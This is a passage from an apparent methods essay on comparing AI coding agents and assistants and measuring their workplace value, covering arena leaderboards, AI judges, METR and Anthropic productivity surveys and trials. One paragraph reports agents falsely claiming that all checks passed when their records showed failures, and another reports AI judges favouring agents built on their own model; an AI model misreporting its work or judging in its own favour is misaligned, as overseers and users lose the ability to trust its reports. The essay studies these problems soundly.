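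None of these studies seems to have had people use two assistants on matched tasks, measured their results with each, and then checked whether each person chose the assistant that had helped them more. The debugging study by Bo and colleagues, in which students overlooked a large difference in how much the chatbots helped them, came close, but it asked for ratings instead of choices, and each student used each chatbot only once.

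A fuller experiment could work as follows:

1. The researchers prepare pairs of tasks and check on other people that the two tasks in each pair are about equally hard.
2. Participants see sample outputs from both assistants and choose one.
3. They do several tasks with each assistant. Chance decides which assistant they use first and which task of each pair they do with it.
4. They choose again, answering separately which assistant helped them more and which they would rather keep.
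5. They see their own times and scores and answer both questions a third time.
6. They do further tasks with either the assistant they wanted to keep or the other one, again decided by chance.

Comparing the answers from steps 2 and 4 would show how much people learn from using the assistants. Any change in step 5 would show how much their earlier answers depended on mistaken beliefs about their results. Asking separately which assistant helped more and which one people would rather keep distinguishes whether they can tell what helped them from whether they prefer it. For example, someone who correctly says that assistant A made her faster but would rather keep B can tell which one helped her and has another reason for her choice.

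Participants would need to do more than one task with each assistant. Suppose one assistant saves a person ten minutes per task on average, but her times on matched tasks vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The better assistant will have the shorter time in only 64% of comparisons after one task with each, and the shorter average in 84% after eight tasks with each. With one task each, a person who always recognised the better assistant would therefore seem to be wrong in more than a third of cases. Researchers should compare people's choices with the level of agreement that perfect judgement would produce, which is below 100%.

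The last step avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing which assistant was better for each person. The researchers only have to compare the average results of people who got the assistant they wanted with those of people who got the other. They could also compare the first group with people who all got whichever assistant had the better average results in step 3. If people who got their choice did no better, letting users choose may still make them happier, but it doesn't improve their measured results.

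## Comparing agents in real work

People comparing two short answers on a website can usually read both within a minute, and neither answer changes anything outside the page. Agents edit files, send messages and may take hours. Evaluators who want votes from people doing real work have to fit the comparison into that work, which affects who votes and how carefully.

### Two suggestions in a code editor

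*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows programmers two ways to continue their code, one above the other, each from a different AI model. Pressing Tab inserts the top suggestion and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing. The extension puts the suggestions in random order. It also waits for the slower model before showing them, so a model can't win by being faster.

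Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, about seven each. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 per vote. A low voting rate is expected because suggestions appear automatically when the programmer pauses, often when she doesn't want any. But a missing vote could mean that both suggestions were bad or that she never looked at them. Users were also less likely to accept either suggestion after a longer wait, so the researchers paired fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

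The median vote took 7 seconds, which Chi and colleagues see as a sign that users considered both suggestions. However, users chose the top suggestion in 86% of votes, taking a median of 6 seconds, compared with 9 for the bottom one. Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but it is long enough to read the top suggestion and accept it without looking at the other. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were comparing them, but users who chose the top one did not take longer.

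Showing the suggestions in random order stops users' habit of picking the top one from favouring any model, but the habit still makes the models look more alike. Suppose 72% of votes go to the top suggestion automatically and the other 28% are real comparisons, split evenly between top and bottom. The top suggestion then wins 86% of votes, as it did in Copilot Arena, and a model that wins 70% of the real comparisons wins only 55.6% of all votes. Copilot Arena's scores imply that the best of its ten models would beat the worst in 55.5% of votes, so users who did compare the suggestions may have had much stronger preferences than the scores suggest.

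Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Copilot Arena votes in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, keeping only votes for the second suggestion because users may accept the first without really looking at the alternative. This removes the careless votes for the first suggestion, but also all the careful ones. The remaining votes probably over-represent pairs in which the second suggestion was clearly better, since users who found the first acceptable had little reason to read the second.

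Copilot Arena's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking on coding questions, but at most 0.1 with most fixed benchmarks, which are sets of programming problems with automatic tests. These figures are rough because they cover only ten models. The true value behind the 0.62 could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9, so chat votes may not predict Copilot Arena's ranking much better than the benchmarks do.

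Chatbot Arena and Copilot Arena may rank models differently because their tasks differ. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions include any code, and 2.6% involve filling a gap in existing code. In Copilot Arena, every suggestion has to fit existing code, and most fill a gap in it. Win rates within Copilot Arena also varied with the type of work. For 31% of model pairs, the win rate differed by more than about 17 percentage points between web development and algorithm problems. It differed that much between Python and other programming languages for only 7% of pairs.

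Votes also depend on the software around a model. Many chat models were almost unusable for filling gaps in code until the researchers told them to repeat some of the surrounding code and automatically trimmed the repetition. In a separate test, this raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56% to 73% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 7% to 49%. With worse instructions, the same models would presumably have lost many more votes.

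### Running two agents on one task

Copilot Arena also let users request larger changes. According to LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Code Editing Leaderboard and Insights*, users could highlight some code, describe what they wanted and choose between two edited versions. The programmer still had to accept a version to make the change. An agent may act without waiting for approval, which makes it harder to compare two agents on the same task.

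Suppose a user asks two agents to clear her inbox. If both work in the real inbox, a customer may get two replies, or the second agent may find nothing left to do. Each agent therefore needs its own copy, but no customers will write back to a copied inbox. Code is easier to copy. Arena Mode in Windsurf, Cognition's code editor, gives two agents the same request and hides the names of their models until the user has seen what the agents do. Each agent works in a separate copy of the project, and the user pays for both agents. According to Windsurf's documentation, the copies by default contain only files tracked by Git, a program that records versions of code. An agent could therefore fail because a local settings file is missing, unless the user arranges to copy it.

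When agents do the same task one after the other, the user learns from the first run. If the first agent discovers that a fault lies in the date settings, the user can tell the second agent where to look, and it may finish in 20 minutes instead of 30. An agent that always goes first will seem slower for this reason alone. Choosing the order at random cancels the effect over many tasks, but someone who compares two agents only once can't tell how much the order mattered.

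Running the agents at the same time avoids this problem until one of them needs a reply. On SWE Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena*, people give a coding task to two anonymous agents, look at the changes each has made in its own copy of the code, and can send follow-up messages before they vote. A user who has seen one agent find the bug can tell the other where it is. Sending both agents the same messages would prevent that, but the answer to one agent's question may make no sense to the other.

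Evaluators must also decide whether to count speed. Copilot Arena holds back the faster model's suggestion until the other is ready, but Arena Mode doesn't. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* explains that users can vote for an agent that finished first and was good enough. Counting speed makes sense if the goal is to find out which agent people would rather work with, but someone who votes before the slower agent finishes hasn't compared the results.

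Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives the final results, from June 30, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 1,098 Elo points and Claude Opus 4.5 second with 1,081. Their margins of error were 14 and 19 points, so their order is uncertain. Grok Code Fast 1 had 911 points, which means users would prefer Opus 4.6 to it about 75% of the time. xAI designed Grok Code Fast 1 to be fast, so speed evidently wasn't enough to win.

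Luck can also decide a comparison between two single runs. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on 16 coding tasks, each with two different simulated users, and ran each of the 32 cases five times. The agent passed the automatic checks every time in 15 cases, never in one, and only some of the time in the other 16. These counts imply that if the agent ran the same case twice, one run would pass and the other fail about a quarter of the time, so someone who unknowingly compared this agent with itself would often see a clear winner.

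### The time it takes to compare long work

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, measured how long experts need for a careful comparison. Two AI systems had each written plans and programs for testing other agents. For every case, three experts separately studied the agent to be tested and records of its runs, read both plans and both programs, and chose a winner on each of five criteria. This took an average of 68 minutes. For 40 cases and three experts, the total is

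68 × 40 × 3 = 8,160 minutes = 136 hours

Each expert also had two hours of training. The experts compared plans and programs rather than two agents' runs on the same task, but comparing long runs requires a similar kind of reading. At seven seconds a vote, people could judge about 70,000 pairs of code suggestions in 136 hours.

The 136 hours were enough because the experts had a strong preference. They favoured EvalAgent, the researchers' own system, in 79.5% of judgements and the other system in 10%. Closely matched agents would take too long to compare this way. At the same pace, the roughly 2,400 choices needed to tell a 52% win rate from an even one would take 2,720 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

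The experts agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92), so the second and third opinions on each case added little information. If each expert had judged different cases, apart from a few shared ones to check agreement, they could have covered nearly three times as many in the same hours.

Showing people only the final result would save time but could mislead them. Podivilov and colleagues found that agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sometimes reported that all checks had passed when the record showed failures. A user who read only the report might prefer such an agent to one that reported a failure.

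### AI judges that read whole runs

The company Explyt, which also sells a coding agent, made AgentLens, a set of coding tasks for comparing agents. An AI plays the user, who is either relaxed or mildly rude, and automatic tests check the results where possible. An AI judge then reviews the whole run for five qualities: the end result, how well the agent followed instructions, avoidable mistakes, how it used tools, and how pleasant it was to work with.

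For a side-by-side review, the judge gets the records of two agents' runs on the same task, along with earlier reviews of both on one quality. It lists the differences, uses evidence from the records to say which agent did better on each, and scores the size of the gap. Developers can use these explanations to find faults. When Explyt compared two versions of its agent, a review traced some of the bad behaviour to a crash, barely evident in the final answer, that happened when the agent used several tools at once.

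Podivilov and colleagues chose AI judges partly because people find long runs exhausting to read. In their small, informal experiments, an AI judge seemed to agree with people at least as often as people agreed with one another, but the researchers don't treat the result as conclusive.

They also checked for two kinds of bias. Swapping the order of the agents hardly changed the scores. But when GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same runs by agents using those two models, they picked different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons. In 29 of the 36, each judge favoured the agent that used its own model. These included all 11 disagreements about pleasantness. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average. The pleasantness scores are also doubtful because no person had worked with either agent.

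Mittal and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 13 AI judges of code on choices that programmers had made while working or chatting with an AI. For code suggestions, the best judge matched the programmer's choice 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a sample of 30 suggestions, the majority view of human reviewers matched the programmer's choice 83% of the time. The AI judges gave more weight than programmers did to whether the code seemed to work and less to whether it was clear. In chats, the judges preferred longer explanations, while programmers preferred shorter ones.

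High agreement with experts can also be weak evidence that an AI judge can replace them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an AI judge picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but it matched them on individual criteria only 75% of the time. A judge that named EvalAgent every time, without reading anything, would have matched them about 80% of the time. A better test would use cases in which the experts don't nearly always prefer the same side.

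AgentLens also shows how much an agent's score depends on the program that runs the model and gives it tools. The table lists overall scores out of 100 for three Claude models in Explyt's own program and in Claude Code.

| Model | Explyt's program | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 63.6 |

Opus did better in Explyt's program and Haiku did better in Claude Code, although Opus also ran at a different effort setting in each. These differences are probably not luck, because when Podivilov and colleagues repeated a test of another model five times, its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9. An evaluator therefore can't adjust for the program by adding the same bonus to every model's score, and has to compare the agents in the form in which people will use them.

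Two agents can also earn similar scores in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 64.8, but in the side-by-side reviews, Pro followed instructions more closely while Flash completed more of the work. A user who wants to approve every step would probably prefer Pro, and one who wants to come back to a finished task might prefer Flash.

### Who votes

The people who vote may want different things from the people who will use the agent. Copilot Arena advertised in open-source communities and offered its users no compensation except free access to models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) instead recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. The study, called HUMAINE, covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country.

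Participants chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two anonymous models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. The median comparison took 15 minutes, which cost £2.25 at the pay rate of £9 an hour. At that cost, the study's roughly 24,000 comparisons came to about £54,000 in pay.

Preferences varied most with age. Across age groups, the 28 models' ranks differed from their overall ranks by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger effect of age, because it would also have shifted ranks across ethnic and political groups.

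Differences in rank can exaggerate differences in preference, since many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But even a moderate difference in preference between groups of users can change the result if the voters don't represent the people who will use the agent. Suppose 60% of younger users and 40% of older users prefer agent A to agent B. If four-fifths of the voters are young, A wins 56% of the votes. In a firm with equal numbers of younger and older staff, each agent would win half. Petrova and colleagues correct for this by weighting their results to match census data, but a firm would need to weight them to match its own staff.

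HUMAINE measured preferences about conversations, so its rankings may not apply to agents. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. The participants also had no real work that depended on the answers.

Trust, ethics and safety hardly came up in these conversations, and participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on them, compared with only 10% of overall comparisons. The models may have been equally safe, or people may have had nothing to judge them by. To compare the safety of agents, an evaluator needs tasks in which an agent could do something unsafe, such as deleting files without permission.

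### When providers compete for votes

Another problem with public leaderboards is that the companies that make the models want to win. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that the site's scores influence billions of dollars of investment. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few providers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. They report that one provider tested 27 versions.

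Publishing only the best result raises a provider's score even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose a provider tests 27 identical versions and each gets 2,000 votes. The random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 8 Elo points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations, or 16 points, too high. With only three versions, the highest score will on average be about 7 points too high.

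The gain is larger when there are few votes, which is likely for agents that take a long time to compare. With 200 votes per version, the standard deviation of each score is about 25 points, and the best of 27 identical versions will score almost 50 points too high on average. That is enough to change the order of many agents with similar scores.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, said it planned to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions and to mark which models it had retired. It also argued that the bias from picking the best score disappears quickly. This is plausible if the published version keeps collecting votes, because the new votes played no part in the selection. In the example with 2,000 votes per version, another 8,000 votes would reduce the error from 16 points to about 3.

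But new votes don't remove every advantage of private testing. If the versions really differ, the provider can release the one voters like best, and its score will stay high. This benefits users if voters like what helps them, but a provider that tries 27 versions is more likely to find one that wins by being agreeable or persuasive. Letting every provider test several versions makes the rules more equal, but companies that can afford more versions will still gain more.

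According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues propose keeping the results of all tested versions visible, limiting how many versions a provider can submit at once, and showing different providers' models to users more evenly. Visible results would help most with the first problem, because readers could see that a winning score was the best of 27 attempts.

Competition between providers can distort fixed benchmarks too. Reiter (2025) describes how the researcher Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter explains that OpenAI had changed the test setup in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless. An organisation choosing an agent can avoid much of this problem by running the comparison itself, with the released versions, on tasks that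 the providers haven't seen.

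## Measuring usefulness in the workplace: surveys, trials and their costs

An organisation that has chosen an agent usually wants to know how much it helps staff with their work. Surveying staff is cheap but unreliable. A randomised trial measures results, but it costs more and requires people to do some of their work without AI, which many programmers no longer wanted to do by 2026.

### Value and speed

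An employee who knew exactly how AI had changed her work could still answer a question about speed very differently from one about value. Speed is how quickly she finishes tasks with AI compared with without it, while value is how much more her work is worth to her, her team or her managers.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 36 of them on her usual work, where AI makes no difference, and four using AI to build a website that displays her data. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours, so she would never have built it. That week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more to her project than another four hours of her usual work, AI has added nothing to the value of her week. Even if it is worth twice that, her week is worth only 10% more than it would have been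 without AI.

METR calculated the figure of 3.9 and points out that people can read the speed question in two ways. The researcher gets 3.9 if she counts the tasks she actually did, but no speedup if she counts only the tasks she would have done anyway. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have answered the company's surveys by counting the tasks they actually did, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

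A survey question about speed can also miss a benefit. If the website reveals a fault in the data that would have ruined the project, its value has little to do with how long it would have taken to build without the assistant.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and there were also 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which went roughly like this:

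- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many people with your skills and knowledge, but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the figure for value to be lower, because people use AI partly for easy tasks of little value, but it had expected a larger gap.

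METR could also check the answers to the value questions against one another. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should say that they would have produced half the value, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to these questions. It had also expected people to name more replacements than months, because two people who have to coordinate usually get less done than one person with twice the time, but the answers did not clearly show this. Overall, the three measures of value were moderately correlated.

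METR gave respondents points for implausible answers, such as reporting shares of their working time that added up to at least 150%, or saying that AI had raised the value of their work but slowed them down. It removed the 10 people out of 359 who had more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no points. Such checks can catch careless or inconsistent answers, but someone who firmly believes that AI has doubled their output, when it has really added 10%, will pass all of them.

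METR examined seven people who had reported a gain of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of the work more than its value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers out of 349 hardly affect the median, so the typical answer could still be about right.

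METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know how much the developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged their own speed, and METR leans towards thinking this made the staff's estimates lower and more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. If knowing about one trial can change people's answers, other people's answers may also depend partly on what they have read about AI.

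Respondents also estimated the gain in value at other dates, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls in the middle of the early-2025 trial, which measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, but they remembered that period about as favourably as the developers in the trial saw it at the time.

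The results also depend on who replied. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although its staff and their contacts responded far more often. When so few people reply, a small difference in interest can greatly change the sample. If half of the people on a mailing list are heavy users of AI, and 3% of them respond compared with 1% of the others, heavy users will make up three-quarters of the sample. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, so having too many heavy users in the sample would raise the median.

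### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has asked its employees similar questions, usually in less detail. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, along with 53 interviews. Participants said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive.

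Later surveys accompanied the release of new models. According to METR, fewer than 20 people answered each of the surveys on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, while 130 answered a Slack poll about Claude Mythos Preview. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. In a group of 18, for example, one person answering 20 instead of 2 raises the mean by 1.

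For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees to help decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey in detail.

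The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it, so the risk could be large even if everyone gave that answer. This is a severe case of the problem with short rating scales. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the survey's title and first sentence that it would help Anthropic rule in or out "ASL-4", a capability level that requires stricter safeguards under the company's policy. The main question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers it plausible that this encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.

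Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. However, because Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers, it would have missed any answer that was too low because an employee had misread the question. One of the five never answered the question directly, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

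METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report of such automation.

### The dispute over a fourfold gain

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that employees put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by an AI safety organisation, objects that Anthropic published neither the exact question nor how long people had spent answering it. Without the question, a gain of 4 times could mean several things:

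| Possible meaning | What a gain of 4 times would imply |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | AI is as useful as everyone thinking, writing and holding meetings four times as fast |
| More staff | AI is as useful as having four times as many employees |
| Faster completion of current work | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |

Making everyone faster is much more useful than hiring more people, because people who work in parallel have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others finish. The post estimates, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as making everyone about 1.55 times as fast. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that asking about current work ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. The researcher with the website would report 3.9 times for her current work, although the value of that work might have risen by only 10%.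 So 4 times and 1.55 times could both be accurate answers to different questions.

The definition also affects how worrying the number is. Redwood Research estimates that making all staff four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling progress would require making staff a little over five times as fast. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. A fourfold gain is therefore far from doubling progress on Anthropic's view, but close to it by Redwood Research's calculation.

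Records of finished work can provide a rough check on such answers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR converts this into a gain in research output with a standard formula from economics:

gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code and that the new code is as useful per line as the old. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the gain is 2.1 times. Employees may also write code that adds little to the research, perhaps because they enjoy working with agents. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

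### Employee surveys in METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys were a small part of METR's assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

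By then, employees were reporting much larger gains. They answered informal Slack polls with emoji in October 2026, and their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The public part of the case depends more on benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on a score that combines many benchmarks. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Benchmarks avoid errors caused by users' mistaken beliefs, but they measure how fast the models improved, not how much each employee gained from using them. METR also relied on internal data, much of it open to several interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic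 in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A 12-fold gain for employees could be compatible with only a doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers an explanation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast.
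2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes more and more work, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

The estimate of ten is close to the 12 that employees reported, but Cotra calls it very uncertain. Under Redwood Research's formula, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, a gain of only about five times would produce the same doubling. An average answer of 5 in the Slack polls would also have seemed to fit, so the agreement is weak evidence that employees can judge their own gains.

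### METR's second trial of AI tools

METR began its second trial of AI use by software developers in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code projects. As before, the developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
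|---|---|---|
| From the earlier trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others took part but held back certain tasks. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

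A trial understates the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If she holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers seven tasks, and AI cuts their total from 14 hours to 13, a saving of only 7%. A larger sample would not correct this, because she would keep holding back the same kind of task.

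The lower pay probably biased the result in the same direction. METR paid $150 an hour in the earlier trial and $50 in this one. A developer who dislikes working without AI might put up with it for $150 but not for $50, so the cut would mainly have driven away the people who expected AI to help them most. Some of those who stayed were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it was.

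When developers run several agents at once, it also becomes unclear how long a task takes. Suppose a programmer starts an agent on a bug, works on something else for 30 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the fix. If she would have needed 30 minutes to fix the bug herself, the task took 10 minutes longer by the clock but used 20 fewer minutes of her own time. The direction of the error depends on which time she records. METR thought that this error mattered less than the selection effects, and that the same was true of differences in the code itself, such as how many tests developers wrote with and without AI.

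METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. The selection effects seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers are likely to include the most active users of AI. The conclusion also relies partly on conversations with the developers, the kind of evidence the trial was supposed to improve on.

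In a future trial, developers could do fewer of their tasks without AI. Many objected to doing half of them this way, but might accept one in ten. The precision of the result depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tasks done without AI. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for one task in ten, so the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks to be equally precise. Developers could also list the tasks they hold back from the trial and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The forecasts might be wrong, but they would at least show how much work the trial was missing and how it differed from the rest.

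### Fixed tasks and randomizing people

When researchers choose the tasks, participants can't withhold the ones that AI would speed up most. In the Copilot trial, for example, every programmer had to write the same small web server. People can still refuse to take part, or give up if they are assigned to work without AI, and a short exercise may suit AI much better than a firm's usual work does. A firm can make the tasks more representative by drawing them at random from its own recent work and giving them to employees who haven't seen them, although those employees would lack the background of a colleague on the project.

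Another option is to assign people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This also prevents them from holding back individual tasks and, unlike METR's design, lets people with AI change what they work on. After a few months, an employer could compare the value of what the two groups produced, including any websites that nobody would have built by hand.

METR expects this design to make refusals worse, since the people without AI would have to go without it completely. It is also less precise, because ordinary differences between people no longer cancel out. Suppose the time that developers take for similar work has a standard deviation of 50% of the average. If 57 developers are in two nearly equal groups, the 95% margin of error is at least

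1.96 × 50% × √(1/28 + 1/29) = 26 percentage points

The interval for the new developers in METR's second trial was about 12 points either side of the estimate. Matching that precision would take about 270 people. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would reduce that number, because researchers could compare each person with their own past work.

METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These would probably reduce refusals, but a week-long trial can't show whether people's code causes problems a month later or whether they lose skills.

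### Managers and payments for giving up AI

To improve surveys, METR recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity inside the company, since they are closer to decisions about AI spending and might be less biased. This is sensible for questions of value, because a manager can see whether a team is producing more work that matters. But a manager may also have approved the spending and want it to look worthwhile. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the outside experts in METR's early-2025 trial were further off than the developers. Nobody seems to have checked managers' estimates against a trial, and a firm would need to do so before relying on them.

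Asking what people would give up for AI makes them weigh it against something else they want. The median participant in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. If pay exactly matched the value of people's work, and they would lose 29% of it without AI, then their work would be about 1.4 times as valuable with AI (1/0.71), which is at the low end of the survey's answers about value.

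METR regards this as weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people offered more than their estimated salary. Employees also have little reason to pay for something that mainly benefits their employer. METR proposes asking what the employer would need to be paid, and asking about other tools, such as the internet, to see whether people give absurdly high figures for those as well.

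It also proposes sometimes actually taking the AI away. For example, researchers could ask each person to name the smallest payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the payment they named, they receive the drawn price and lose access for the month. Otherwise, nothing changes. Naming a false figure can only hurt them, because they might lose AI for less than it is worth to them or miss a payment they would have accepted.

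This would be expensive. Half of the participants would want more than 29% of their pay to go without AI, which is $2,900 a month for someone earning $10,000. A single fixed offer would also attract mainly the people who value AI least, whereas random prices show what everyone asked for. Even then, the amounts people ask for reflect what they believe AI is worth to them, including any pleasure or relief it gives them. A programmer who wrongly thinks that AI saves her ten hours a week will honestly ask for too much. To detect her mistake, the researchers would have to compare her work in the months with and without AI.

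### Simulated users

Some researchers have tried to avoid the cost of human participants by having an AI model play the user. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) first collected 909 real conversations between 107 people and nine AI models. In each conversation, a person worked with one model on a maths problem or a piece of writing and rated it from 1 to 10. Each conversation took more than 20 minutes, and collecting them all cost about $10,000, or $11 each.

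OpenAI's GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and an AI model rated the assistants. GPT-4o tended to be too wordy and polite, so the researchers gave it profiles of the real users, including how much maths they knew and how long their messages were. This raised the correlation between the simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulations cost under 33 cents per conversation, less than 3% of the cost of the human evaluation.

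These correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's conversations about problems of one level of difficulty. With so few groups, the true correlation for maths could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9. Individual users also varied widely. In 34 cases, two people used the same assistant on the same maths problem. Their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of these cases, and in 35% only one of the two got the right answer. A firm can't use an average from simulated users to learn which of its employees an assistant helps. The profiles also came from real conversations, so an evaluator who wants to simulate a new group of users would first have to collect conversations from that group.

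A more basic limit is that Dou and colleagues tested the simulated ratings against human ratings, which can be a poor measure of usefulness. A perfect simulation of the students in the study by Bo and colleagues would rate the agreeable chatbot as highly as the one that helped them find faults in their programs. Simulated users also can't show whether a tutor teaches, because a simulated student that reaches the right answer may have been able to solve the problem from the start. Simulated users are better suited to finding confusing or annoying assistants before real users try them.

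### What each method costs

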